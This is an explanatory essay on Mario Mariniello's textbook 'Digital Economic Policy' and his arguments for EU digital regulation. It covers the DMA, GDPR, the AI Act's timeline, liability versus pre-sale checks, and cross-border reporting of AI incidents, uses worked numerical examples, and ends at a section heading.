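# Mario Mariniello's book "Digital Economic Policy" (2022) and its case for regulating digital markets

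## What is the book, and how was it received?

Mario Mariniello's *Digital Economic Policy* is a textbook on the economics of digital markets and the European Union's efforts to govern them. Mariniello is an economist at Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. Oxford University Press published the book on 21 July 2022, with the subtitle *The Economics of Digital Markets from a European Union Perspective*. Its topics include telecoms networks, personal data, online platforms, disinformation and artificial intelligence. That same week, EU governments gave final approval to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets duties in advance for the largest platforms to keep markets open and fair. Readers who have seen the title "Digital Empowerment" attributed to Mariniello are probably looking for this book, the only one that Bruegel and the College of Europe list for him.

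### The author

Mariniello trained in industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and how some come to dominate a market. He received his doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence in 2008, after a first degree in political science and a master's in economics. His current Bruegel staff profile, *Mario Mariniello*, also lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from 2025.

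By then, Mariniello was well into a career that has alternated between the think tank Bruegel and the European Commission, the EU's executive. An older Bruegel profile dates his first Commission job to 2007–2012. He worked on the Chief Economist Team of the competition department, DG Competition, where he developed the economic analysis for antitrust and merger cases in technology and transport. This work calls for different skills, since economists on antitrust cases examine past conduct that may have harmed competition, while those on merger cases forecast what the combined firm would do.

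After working at Bruegel as a competition policy fellow, Mariniello became digital adviser at the European Political Strategy Centre, an in-house think tank serving Jean-Claude Juncker, Commission president from 2014 to 2019. There he led the work on the Digital Single Market, the EU's programme for removing national barriers to online trade and services. He then returned to Bruegel to launch and run a project on the future of work, which examined how AI affects jobs and welfare systems. His Bruegel work from that period covers gig workers' rights, which platforms the DMA would regulate, and the workplace use of biometric technologies, meaning AI that draws inferences about people from data on their bodies.

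Around the time the book came out, Mariniello was back at the European Commission, working on workplace AI in its employment department, DG Employment. He is now a senior fellow at Bruegel.

He also teaches a course called "Digital Economy" at the Warsaw campus, in Natolin, of the College of Europe, a postgraduate school of European studies. The college's faculty profile, *Mario Mariniello*, describes the course as an economist's framework for understanding and discussing the Commission's digital agenda. The publisher's note on the author lists the subject he taught at Natolin and at the University of Namur as "Digital Economic Policy". The book has the same title, so it probably grew out of his lectures.

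Mariniello has spent most of his career in the Commission or close to it. The book is meant to train advisers to do roughly the job he did under Juncker. He therefore knows at first hand how digital proposals take shape in Brussels and, unsurprisingly, approaches the subject from the regulator's point of view.

### What the book contains

The book runs to 498 pages, and booksellers list Mariniello's intended readers as students, postgraduates and researchers. Mariniello divides the material into 15 chapters in four parts:

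- Part 1, on the digital economy in general, has chapters on its main features, on the facts about Europe's version of it, and on technology in the Covid-19 pandemic.
- Part 2, on infrastructure, covers connectivity, the data economy, digital government and cybersecurity.
- Part 3, on markets, covers online platforms, their liability for content, e-commerce and the sharing economy.
- Part 4, on society, covers employment, digital inequality, disinformation and, last of all, artificial intelligence.

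The book has an appendix, "Microeconomics: A Toolkit", which suggests that Mariniello expected some readers to come from law or politics and know little economics.

Only four of the fifteen chapters in *Digital Economic Policy* cover platforms, such as Google and Amazon, and the markets around them. The part on infrastructure covers data along with networks and cybersecurity, and the part on society covers AI along with jobs and inequality. Mariniello's case for public rules on platforms and data, and his views on regulating AI, are part of a much wider survey of what an EU government department might have to deal with.

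According to the publisher's description, the book is meant above all to train students who could one day give "informed and economically sound advice" to someone in charge of digital policy in the EU. An adviser has to say what has gone wrong in a market, which remedies are available, and whether a given remedy would do more harm than the problem, whereas someone writing a polemic against the tech giants has already chosen the culprits and wants the reader to take a side.

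The book is not neutral, however. According to the same description, public authorities "must take a pro-active role" in writing the rules of new markets before problems become entrenched, and some areas "beg for policy action". This is because whoever shapes the rules now will have more influence over the economy and society for years, which is also why interested parties put so much pressure on digital policymakers. The book therefore starts from a position that favours intervention and aims to teach students how to choose among interventions.

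Mariniello wants the state to act against disinformation, but he rejects the popular proposal to stop people from hiding their identity online. He called it an emotional response in *How Well Is the EU Regulating the Digital Space?*, an interview with BRINK, a business site of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. He was working at the Commission at the time but speaking for himself. He argued that people who spread falsehoods on purpose have the means to get around a ban on anonymity, while the ban might keep some ordinary users from speaking at all, so the result could be worse than having no ban.

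### The economic vocabulary

Arguments of this sort rely on a few terms from microeconomics. The broadest is *market failure*, which means that free exchange leaves people worse off than they could be, so public action might help. For example, a fibre line to a remote village may be worth more to the residents, school and local employers together than it costs, yet no operator builds it because none can charge everyone who benefits. Even then, the state should not necessarily pay for the line, since subsidies and rules have drawbacks of their own.

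One common source of market failure is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that the parties to a transaction ignore because it falls on other people. In the interview, Mariniello gave the example of false news. It travels faster than other news and increases a platform's traffic and profit, while the rest of society bears the damage.

Another source is *information asymmetry*, in which one side of a deal knows much more than the other. A social network knows what it does with its users' data, while its users are given a consent form that, Mariniello told BRINK, nobody reads. This problem matters for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018, because a firm can provide all the required information without its users becoming better informed. Mariniello thought the law was a good step but still needed a lot of work to be effective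 in practice.

A *network effect* occurs when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app with 10 users allows 45 different pairs of people to talk, and one with 20 users allows 190. Users benefit from this growth, but the effect becomes a problem later, when a rival offers a better app and nobody switches because their friends are all on the old one.

Where such effects are strong, other businesses can come to depend on a few companies to reach their customers. In 2022, for instance, an app developer who wanted to sell to iPhone owners had to go through Apple's App Store. The DMA imposes special duties on large platforms in this position, which it calls *gatekeepers*. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has at least 45 million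 monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must also offer the service in at least three member states and have met both user thresholds for three years.

Lawyers and economists also distinguish *ex-ante* rules, which apply before a product is sold, from *ex-post* rules, which apply once it is in use or has done harm. A car must pass safety tests before it is sold (ex ante), and its maker may have to pay damages after a crash (ex post). Competition law on abuses of market power works mostly ex post, and slowly. For example, the Commission opened its investigation of Google's shopping search in 2010 and reached a decision in 2017. The DMA makes part of this regulation ex ante, because gatekeepers must follow its list of duties without the Commission first proving harm in each case.

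### EU digital law in July 2022

Much of the law a student would now look up in such a textbook did not yet exist when this one appeared. An EU regulation starts as a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, then negotiate a common text, and each votes on it. The law enters into force only after it is signed and published in the EU's Official Journal, and companies usually have some further time before they must comply.

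The DMA had been approved but not yet signed when the hardback came out on 21 July 2022. The Commission had proposed it in December 2020, together with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers how online services must handle illegal content and wider risks. The European Commission's *Digital Services Package* (2022), a statement issued on the day of Parliament's vote, presented the two as the first comprehensive rulebook for online platforms. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves agreement with European Parliament over Digital Markets Act* (2022) dates the political deal on the DMA to 24 March 2022, Parliament's approval to 5 July and the Council's to 18 July. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Parliament and EU Council Approve the DMA* (2022), a law firm's bulletin, the approved text still had a bracketed placeholder for the date of application.

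Parliament had adopted the DSA on 5 July, but the Council had not yet voted on it. Linklaters' *Online harms* (2022), a note from another law firm, gave September as the expected date, but the vote took place in October. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, was only a Commission proposal and did not become law until 2024.

The table shows where these and some related laws stood on the day of publication, beside the chapter whose subject comes closest.

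| Law | Subject | Status on 21 July 2022 | Nearest chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Directive (2000) | When online services are liable for users' illegal content | In force | 9, Online Content and Platform Liability |
| GDPR | Personal data | In force, applied since 2018 | 5, The Data Economy |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019) | Fair terms and clear rankings for firms that sell through platforms | In force, applied since 2020 | 8, An Introduction to Online Platforms |
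| Data Governance Act | Sharing of public-sector and other data | In force since June 2022, duties from September 2023 | 5, The Data Economy |
| DMA | Duties of gatekeepers | Approved, awaiting signature and publication | 8, An Introduction to Online Platforms |
| DSA | Illegal content and wider risks online | Text agreed, awaiting the Council's vote | 9, Online Content and Platform Liability |
| NIS 2 Directive | Cybersecurity of important services | Political deal, awaiting final votes | 7, Cybersecurity |
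| AI Act | AI systems, by level of risk | Proposal of April 2021 | 15, Artificial Intelligence |
| Platform Work Directive | Rights of people who work through platforms | Proposal of December 2021 | 12, Technology and Employment |
| Data Act | Access to data from connected products | Proposal of February 2022 | 5, The Data Economy |

Mariniello very probably finished the text before Parliament voted on the DMA and the DSA on 5 July 2022, since a 498-page hardback takes time to edit and print. If so, he could at best describe those two laws as agreed drafts and the AI Act as a plan. The book came out that same month, so it can offer predictions about how well the three laws work in practice, but no evidence. Any evidence-based answers from him have to come from the papers he has written for Bruegel since.

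### Reception

The book seems to have received almost no public attention. Web searches up to December 2026 found no reviews in journals or newspapers, no university reading lists that include the book and no later work that cites it. Some citations and reading lists may well exist, since they are often behind paywalls or on internal course sites. Journals also review textbooks less often than research monographs or books for a general audience, and a textbook written around pending legislation dates quickly.

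Some libraries appear to have bought the book. Texas A&M University offers it in electronic form, classified under European economic history and conditions in the Library of Congress system, and the University of the Philippines also lists it in its catalogue. These entries show that students can get the book, but not that any teacher assigned it or that anyone thought it good. Bookshops reprint the publisher's description, and one also shows customer ratings, but these include no comments on the contents.

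The lack of reviews is therefore weak evidence for or against the book's quality, but it leaves readers with no published assessment by an independent economist or lawyer to compare with the publisher's account.

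## Why does he think digital markets need public rules?

The premise of Mariniello's book is that governments should write the rules of new digital markets before problems become entrenched. In a later Bruegel policy brief, *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), he argued that once an economy has adapted to a technology, regulation can hardly change its course. Economists call this path dependency, and their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists had learned it and offices had bought it, so few would have switched to a better layout. Similarly, a ban on tracking web users would have disrupted little in 1995, but today it would disrupt how many publishers and advertisers make money.

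Governments know least about a technology when it is new. Mariniello recognized this, and told BRINK in 2022 that nobody should start regulating something that does not exist yet. His example was the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. He expected the problems of existing platforms to reappear there and perhaps get worse. He wanted officials to get involved while a technology takes shape, rather than wait for companies to present a finished product. He also wanted them to use digital tools themselves, because people who regulate what they do not know will probably get it wrong. His advice is sensible, but it leaves open when officials should start regulating a market.

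### What goes wrong when governments stay out

In the interview, Mariniello rejected a hands-off approach partly because societies have become more unequal as they have become more digital. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, since tax policy, trade and house prices also affect inequality. But he later described how digital markets can shift wealth towards large companies. The more an online shop knows about its customers, the closer it can get to charging each of them the most they would pay. Economists call the extreme case first-degree price discrimination, and the Bruegel brief cites the 2022 book for an overview.

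Suppose a product costs €5 to supply and three customers would pay €10, €8 and €6 for it. A shop that must charge everyone the same price earns the most at €8, where it sells two units and makes a €6 profit. The first customer is €2 better off, and the third goes without. A shop that knows what each customer would pay charges them €10, €8 and €6 and makes €9. The total gain has risen from €8 to €9, but the shop now keeps all of it. Mariniello argues that buyers may find this unfair even though the total is larger, and that a government may reasonably agree with them. Part of his case for rules therefore rests on fairness and would hold even if markets worked perfectly.

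The rest of Mariniello's case is about markets that work badly, for example when a platform profits from false news. He told BRINK that where competition is weak, users can't punish the platform by leaving because they have no real alternative.

He reasoned about privacy in much the same way. He and other people who care about privacy would tend to choose a social network that used less personal data than another or guarded it better. But they can only do so if a rival exists and if they can tell which service treats them better. Consent forms that nobody reads do not help them compare. Breaking up a monopoly would not make services easier to compare, and clearer forms would not create a rival, so Mariniello asked for a mix of old and new instruments.

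In the Bruegel brief he proposed standard consent requests and more automation to make transparency work. He also welcomed a Commission proposal of November 2025 under which a browser would pass on its user's privacy choices to websites, so people would choose once instead of clicking through a banner on every site. This would reduce consent fatigue, but people would still not know what a company does with their data after they agree.

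### How far competition can go

Mariniello mentioned competition more often than any other remedy in the interview, and a made-up example helps to test it. Suppose a false story earns a platform €10,000 in advertising but costs its users €4,000, perhaps because some buy a useless medicine, and costs people outside the platform €20,000. Society suffers a net loss of €14,000. The table shows what the platform gains or loses by carrying the story.

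| | Weak competition | Strong competition | Platform bears all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Users' loss that the platform bears | €0 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Outsiders' loss that the platform bears | €0 | €0 | €20,000 |
| Result for the platform | +€10,000 | +€6,000 | −€14,000 |

Even if competition forces the platform to compensate its users for their entire loss, it still gains €6,000 by carrying the story. Competition alone would stop it only if the users' loss exceeded €10,000. The outsiders have no accounts to close, so their €20,000 loss does not affect the platform's decision. Competition could make things worse if readers enjoy the story and do not notice the harm, since a platform that removed it would lose traffic to one that kept it.

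Education, another of Mariniello's remedies, has a similar limit. If better schooling halves the readership and all the other figures halve too, the platform still makes €3,000. Education changes the outcome only if readers come to resent false stories enough to leave. The example supports his view that disinformation needs several remedies at once, including a rule that makes platforms take account of people who do not use them. Even so, he said that calling the problem solvable would be an extreme statement.

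The DSA, for example, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks that their services create, take steps to reduce them, and undergo an independent audit every year. The legal analyst Piotr Oliński describes these duties in Stagnaro and Năsulea's *Digital Revival?* (2025), a collection of essays critical of EU technology law. Oliński worries that the law's loose notion of illegal content will lead platforms to delete lawful posts to be safe. But he also reports that under a similar German law, most complaints in the first years did not lead to removal.

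The example also supports Mariniello's objection to a ban on online anonymity, because the platform's €10,000 and the outsiders' €20,000 would hardly change if determined liars got around the ban.

Even where more competition would solve a problem, it may take years to do so. The DMA forbids gatekeepers to obstruct users who want to switch to other services, which should bring in rivals over time. It also forbids them to use private data from the businesses on their platforms to compete against those businesses. Without the second rule, a marketplace could see which toy sells best for an independent shop and then bring out its own version. In the Bruegel brief, Mariniello defends having both rules on the grounds that more competition would eventually make such abuse less likely, but the toy seller needs protection now.

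### The objection that rules hold Europe back

*Digital Revival?* is also a good source for the opposing case. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, published it in February 2025 with the subtitle *How regulation prevents the rise of European tech leaders*. Most of the contributors work for such think tanks in Italy, France, Poland, Romania and Spain. The opening pages list the contributors' posts but no funders. They could be expected to be hostile to regulation, just as a former Commission adviser could be expected to be sympathetic to it, so the evidence matters more than the affiliations.

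Stagnaro and Năsulea's collection opposes regulation, but its contents are milder than its subtitle. In the first chapter, the economist Cécile Philippe blames Europe's lack of large technology companies mainly on finance. At the end of 2022, the EU's stock exchanges were worth €9.9 trillion, about a quarter of the American total. A year earlier, pension funds held assets worth 34% of GDP in the EU, against an average of 100% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Germany, France and Italy pay most pensions out of current contributions, so they have little retirement money to invest in young companies. Philippe wants governments to deal with this shortage of capital first and regulation second.

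In the chapter on the GDPR, Patryk Wachowiec criticises the law more directly. Companies have to map the personal data they hold, document how they use it, train their staff and sometimes hire a data protection officer. Small companies have fewer customers to spread these costs over. Authorities and courts in different countries also interpret the law differently. Poland's highest administrative court, unlike courts elsewhere in the EU, decided that car number plates are not personal data. Finally, companies may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, whereas AI developers want large datasets for uses they cannot yet foresee.

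Each step is plausible, but Wachowiec relies on reasoning and other people's research, and doesn't estimate how much the law has reduced innovation or growth. *Europe's TechReg Paradox*, EPICENTER's July 2025 follow-up, is more specific, attributing fewer app launches, less web tracking and fewer venture capital deals to the GDPR. It is odd to count less web tracking as a harm, since reducing it was much of the point of the law.

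Academic studies have found drawbacks to the GDPR. The research review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites Goldberg and colleagues, who found in data from Adobe that page views and online sales fell 12% after the law took effect. In the Bruegel brief, Mariniello cites a study by Peukert and colleagues, which found that the market for web technology services has become more concentrated since then. He also repeats estimates that compliance costs up to €500,000 a year for small and medium-sized companies and up to €10 million for large organisations. Compliance may therefore take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, since a large organisation's bill is 20 times higher on revenue that may be thousands of times higher.

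Mariniello accepts that the GDPR burdens small companies too much but denies that such rules explain why Europe is behind. In Bruegel's *On tech regulation, the European Union should be bolder* (2025), he cited a European Investment Bank survey in which 51% of companies called a lack of skilled staff a major obstacle to investment, compared with 46% for energy costs, 44% for uncertainty and 32% for regulation. He added that most of the cost of compliance probably comes from national laws. The survey is useful but not conclusive, because it covers existing companies, not start-ups that rules may have deterred, and some of the uncertainty may itself be about regulation.

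The timing of Europe's decline is better evidence. Mariniello pointed out in *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (Bruegel, 2026) that Europe's share of the world's spending on high-tech research fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013. The GDPR has applied only since 2018, so it cannot have caused that decline, although it may have slowed a recovery. He also noted that China's best AI models were by one estimate only two months behind America's, despite strict rules on content and on sending data abroad. This comparison is weaker, because China also shields its companies from American competitors. It shows that a heavily regulated industry can thrive, but not that European rules do no damage.

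The law professor Anu Bradford reaches a similar conclusion. She attributes the gap to Europe's smaller opportunities for growth, its capital markets, and its bankruptcy, immigration and labour rules. Several of these are also public rules, so she doesn't blame technology law for the gap, but she does blame some other European regulation.

### Efficiency and distribution

Mariniello's most original reply is about what the costs mean. He set it out in *Efficiency and Distributive Goals in the EU Tech Regulatory Strategy*, a June 2025 article in the journal *Intereconomics*, and expanded it in the Bruegel brief that November. By then the Commission was preparing to loosen its digital laws and promising to help companies without weakening anyone's protection, which Mariniello thought was often impossible.

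He distinguishes a rule's efficiency effect, which increases the total value an economy creates, from its distributive effect, which changes who gets that value. The Bruegel brief uses a simple model to show how the two effects interact. In the model, regulation produces two goods that voters want in different proportions. One is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that does not come from more labour or capital. The other is "digital fairness", which includes privacy, online safety and protection from discrimination.

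If fairness and productivity could be scored in the same units, a privacy rule might raise fairness by 5 and lower productivity by 2. The total would rise by 3, which in the model is an efficiency effect, while the fall in productivity would be a distributive effect. If the government then removed a duplicate form and productivity recovered by 1 with no loss of privacy, that would be a pure gain. Once no such gains remain, the economy has reached what economists call the production-possibility frontier, where it can have more of one good only by giving up some of the other.

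In the model, Mariniello also assumes that the typical European voter cares more about digital fairness, relative to productivity, than the typical American. He cites surveys in which Germans valued online privacy more than Americans did. If so, the best policy for Europe leaves it with lower productivity than the best policy for the United States. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on EU competitiveness, complained that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. Mariniello replies that a law meant to make companies use less data raises its cost by design.

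He is as hard on the Commission as on its critics. He looked at the official impact assessments for 14 important digital laws proposed since 2019, including the DSA and the DMA, and none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth. In his view, the Commission denied that strict rules had drawbacks when it proposed them, and is now relaxing them while denying that people will lose anything.

In the brief, Mariniello also distinguishes "mitigating" distributive effects from "steering" ones. The DMA's ban on platforms favouring their own services is mitigating, because it moves value from the platforms to their rivals without changing the platforms' business model. The GDPR is steering, because it encourages companies to develop products that need less data. Martin and colleagues found that start-ups in data-heavy industries shifted towards privacy-preserving software in this way. This matters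 for EPICENTER's argument, because a count of app launches does not capture changes in the direction of innovation. However, Mariniello admits that few companies have so far adopted the processing of data on or near people's own devices, a technology he hoped the law would favour.

Mariniello's framework answers part of the objection. A fall in tracking or advertising revenue does not prove that a privacy law is badly made, because protecting privacy may require giving up some of that revenue. But the framework cannot show whether the trade is worthwhile. Adding productivity and fairness together requires deciding how much each is worth relative to the other, and Mariniello and EPICENTER disagree about that. German survey answers do not settle the question for the whole EU. The model also misses some effects in his own examples. It counts a distributive effect only when total productivity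 or total fairness falls, but the ban on self-preferencing could move money from Google to a smaller rival without reducing either.

Defenders of a bad law could also excuse every drawback as something voters wanted. Mariniello partly guards against this by separating deliberate drawbacks from design faults, and he and his critics largely agree on the faults. Stagnaro and Năsulea's contributors want lighter GDPR duties for small companies and a stronger European board to coordinate the national authorities. Mariniello also wants to relieve small companies and make enforcement more uniform. They disagree mainly about the principle that companies should collect no more data than they need.

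Settling that dispute requires knowing how much privacy Europeans have gained in return for the costs. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* found that researchers had mostly studied the law's effects on business and competition, and had done little to measure whether it achieves its aims. Mariniello wants the Commission to start measuring both the costs and the benefits of reforms, including how much they reduce the exposure of personal data to abuse.

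## How does he think AI should be regulated?

The last chapter of *Digital Economic Policy* covers artificial intelligence, but the book came out four months before ChatGPT, so Mariniello's views on today's AI rules are mostly in the articles he has since written for Bruegel.

Mariniello told BRINK in 2022, in answer to a question about AI, that regulators should use digital tools themselves. He added that buying computers or an AI application would not be enough, and that public bodies should work more like the industries they oversee, with less hierarchy and more outsourcing. His advice that officials use the technology is sound, since people who use a chatbot regularly learn that its confident-sounding answers can be wrong. Outsourcing is more doubtful, because an agency that pays consultants to test AI systems may never learn to test them itself, and the consultants may also work for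 AI companies.

### The AI Act at the end of 2026

Most of what Mariniello has written about AI rules concerns the AI Act, which consists largely of ex-ante rules. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Perugini's *Europe's regulatory double bind* lists biometric identification, recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control among these. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must assess its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

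The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments. The new dates below come from Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026). The dates for general-purpose models come from The EU AI Act Newsletter, and the date for the transparency duties comes from *Luminous tubes* (2026), a magazine from the law firm DLA Piper.

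| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into other products |

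So the Commission can already demand documents from a company like OpenAI, evaluate its models and restrict their sale. But a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has another year before the high-risk duties apply.

### Fewer checks before sale, more scrutiny afterwards

Mariniello's fullest statement on the subject is *The right balance*, a policy brief that Bruegel published on 11 June 2026, five days before Parliament approved the delay. To curb harm without stifling the market, he proposes that the EU lighten the duties that companies must meet before they sell an AI system. In return, it would strengthen the monitoring of systems in use, judicial review, and liability, meaning the duty to compensate people for harm.

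The June proposal is compatible with his earlier opposition to the Commission's plan to loosen the rules, provided that the EU adds protection after sale as well as reducing it beforehand. In a March 2026 article for Bruegel, he objected that the Commission's plan would make it easier for companies to train AI on sensitive data, such as people's religion or sexual orientation, which an algorithm could then use against them. The plan would also have let developers who judged their own systems not to be high-risk leave them out of a public EU database. And it would have made fully automated decisions legal in more situations, including decisions to dismiss workers. All of these changes take protection away from people without giving them anything in return, whereas the June proposal would replace some protection before sale with protection afterwards.

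One argument for lighter duties before sale is that companies have struggled to find out what the duties are. In June 2026, less than two months before the original deadline, the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for deciding which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Some manufacturers also had to satisfy the AI Act on top of older safety laws for the same product. The 2026 amendments removed much of this duplication for machinery, though not for every product, according to Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded*. Removing duplicate duties saves manufacturers money without making anyone less safe. But most of the high-risk duties are not duplicates, and cutting those would remove some protection.

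Mariniello argues for more monitoring because people may use AI in ways that nobody foresaw. The AI Act sorts most systems by their intended purpose, so a company can truthfully describe an image editor as harmless and then find that teenagers use it to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Checking the stated purpose would not catch this. "Nudification" was one of his two examples in March. The other was agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, whose harmful effects were still unclear. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, but that duty does not cover an image editor outside the high-risk category. Mariniello also thought that authorities might need better tools for monitoring AI.

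Judicial review usually means a court checks whether a public authority has acted lawfully. It matters to people harmed by AI as well as to companies fined by authorities. Suppose a recruitment system rejects a woman because of her age. Under the AI Act she can complain to the national authority, but the Act gives her no right to take the authority to court if it does nothing. The GDPR gives people that right when they complain about the use of their data. Consumer groups can sue on behalf of many people, but these cases are expensive and hard to fund, as Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* points out.

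### When liability works better than checks

Economists have long compared safety rules with liability. To illustrate the choice with invented figures, suppose companies are about to release 1,000 AI systems, 20 of which would each do €8 million of harm. A check costs €100,000 per system and catches half of the harmful ones. If the law requires a check for every system, companies spend €100 million to prevent €80 million of harm, so society would be €20 million better off without the rule.

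Now suppose the law requires no checks but makes developers pay for all the harm they cause. A developer who knows nothing about its system's risk faces an expected bill of €160,000 (a 2% chance of paying €8 million). A check would halve that, saving €80,000, which is less than the €100,000 it costs. But developers often know more. Suppose 100 of them have seen worrying results in their own tests, and these include all 20 whose systems are harmful. Each of the 100 then faces a 20% chance of paying €8 million, or €1.6 million on average. A check now saves €800,000, so all 100 pay for one. They spend €10 million in total and prevent the same €80 million of harm.

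This result depends on victims being able to prove what harmed them and on developers having the money to pay. If only one victim in ten can prove the cause, a check saves a worried developer only €80,000, and nobody buys one. Nobody buys one either if each developer is a start-up with only €500,000, because it cannot lose more than that and a check saves it only €50,000 on average. The table compares the results, leaving out legal costs.

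| Rule | Spent on checks | Harm done | Total cost | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks and no liability | €0 | €160m | €160m | €0 |
| Checks on all 1,000 systems | €100m | €80m | €180m | €0 |
| Liability that works | €10m | €80m | €90m | €80m |
| Liability, but one victim in ten can prove the cause | €0 | €160m | €160m | €16m |
| Liability, but developers have only €500,000 each | €0 | €160m | €160m | €10m |

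Governments can fix some of these failures. They can require companies to hand over technical records, which makes harm easier to trace, or to carry insurance, as car owners must. But insurance doesn't help when money can't undo the harm. Preventing a nudification app from harming a teenager is worth more than the compensation a court would order its maker to pay, because the court can't delete the pictures from every phone that has received them.

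Checks also do better when each harmful system does more damage. If that damage were €12 million, checking all 1,000 systems would prevent €120 million of harm for €100 million. And if regulators could pick out the 100 worrying systems themselves, mandatory checks on those alone would cost €10 million and work as well as liability, even against developers with no money. The EU tried roughly this with its list of high-risk uses. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on whether officials, working from a list, can spot dangerous systems as well as the people who build them. They may well be able to in recruitment or border control, but it is much harder for an AI agent with no fixed purpose, which is a good reason to want liability as well.

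### Who pays for harm today

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation from a company whose carelessness with AI had caused harm. The AI Act contains few remedies for individuals partly because lawmakers expected this directive to provide them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

A more general law will fill part of the gap. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused their loss, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. When the technology makes proof too difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient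 injured by a faulty medical system could use it. The woman rejected by the recruitment system could not, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

Shaping Tomorrow predicted in July 2026 that courts would constrain AI in Europe more sharply than regulators would for at least a year. That probably won't happen so soon, because the directive applies only to products sold after it takes effect and the first cases will take years. *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, published by CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, is more pessimistic. It calls the existing laws insufficient because small businesses and citizens who use AI bear most of the risk that its developers create.

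In an article for Bruegel on 16 September 2026, Mariniello similarly argued that the EU had built its AI rules around assessing risk before sale and also needed more supervision and liability to deal with harm afterwards. The delay to the high-risk duties was law by then, so companies had the part of his proposed trade that they wanted, at least for a time. The EU had adopted only some of the protections for everyone else that he wanted in return.

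Whether it will do more is uncertain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the rules, including those in the centrist groups that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. A Green member who wants the rules back said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes. A charger that explodes is plainly defective, but an AI system that misreads 2% of X-rays may still be better than the doctors it assists, and a court would have to decide what standard to hold it to.

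Courts would also have to decide which company should pay. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed this problem with Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament. A bank might buy an advice service from a start-up, which built it on an American company's model. If the service ruins a customer, each of the three companies can blame another. Jahangir also notes that AI agents have been involved in incidents during testing, before their developers had put them on the market. The AI Act largely exempts such testing, and the new directive covers only products on the market, so victims would have to rely on ordinary national law.

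Such cases matter even more if Europe mostly uses AI from elsewhere, as Mariniello expects. His Bruegel paper *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe can gain more from regulating AI well and adopting the world's best systems than from developing its own. His view has some support, since private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 came to $471 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the EU. But if Europe relies on foreign systems, a European victim will often have a claim against a developer on another continent. The new directive deals with this by letting victims sue the importer or the developer's representative in the EU.

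### Sharing reports of failures

Monitoring works better if authorities hear about failures in other countries. In another Bruegel article, on 9 November 2026, Mariniello called for the EU to lead a global compact on reporting AI incidents. He wanted a "common floor" for sharing information, a minimum that every participating country would meet and could exceed. In the illustration above, suppose that five of the 20 harmful systems have the same flaw. If the first failure is reported in time for the other four developers to fix their systems, the report prevents €32 million of harm at little more than its own cost.

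Other governments had similar ideas. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary international pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Wong wanted to supplement existing safety information, which comes mostly from the developers of the most advanced models. Finland and Norway said that experts would hold talks, but nobody set a timetable. Countries could build on the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which offers 29 criteria for describing an incident.

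Companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes their control, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). EU law does require makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but countries outside the EU have different rules or none.

Mariniello's proposals on reporting and liability could conflict. A company that reports a failure may give evidence to the people who will sue it, so stricter liability gives it a reason not to report. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Pilots can report near misses in confidence to a NASA-run system, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI compact could treat near misses the same way and still make companies pay when someone gets hurt.

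### Colao's complaint about complexity

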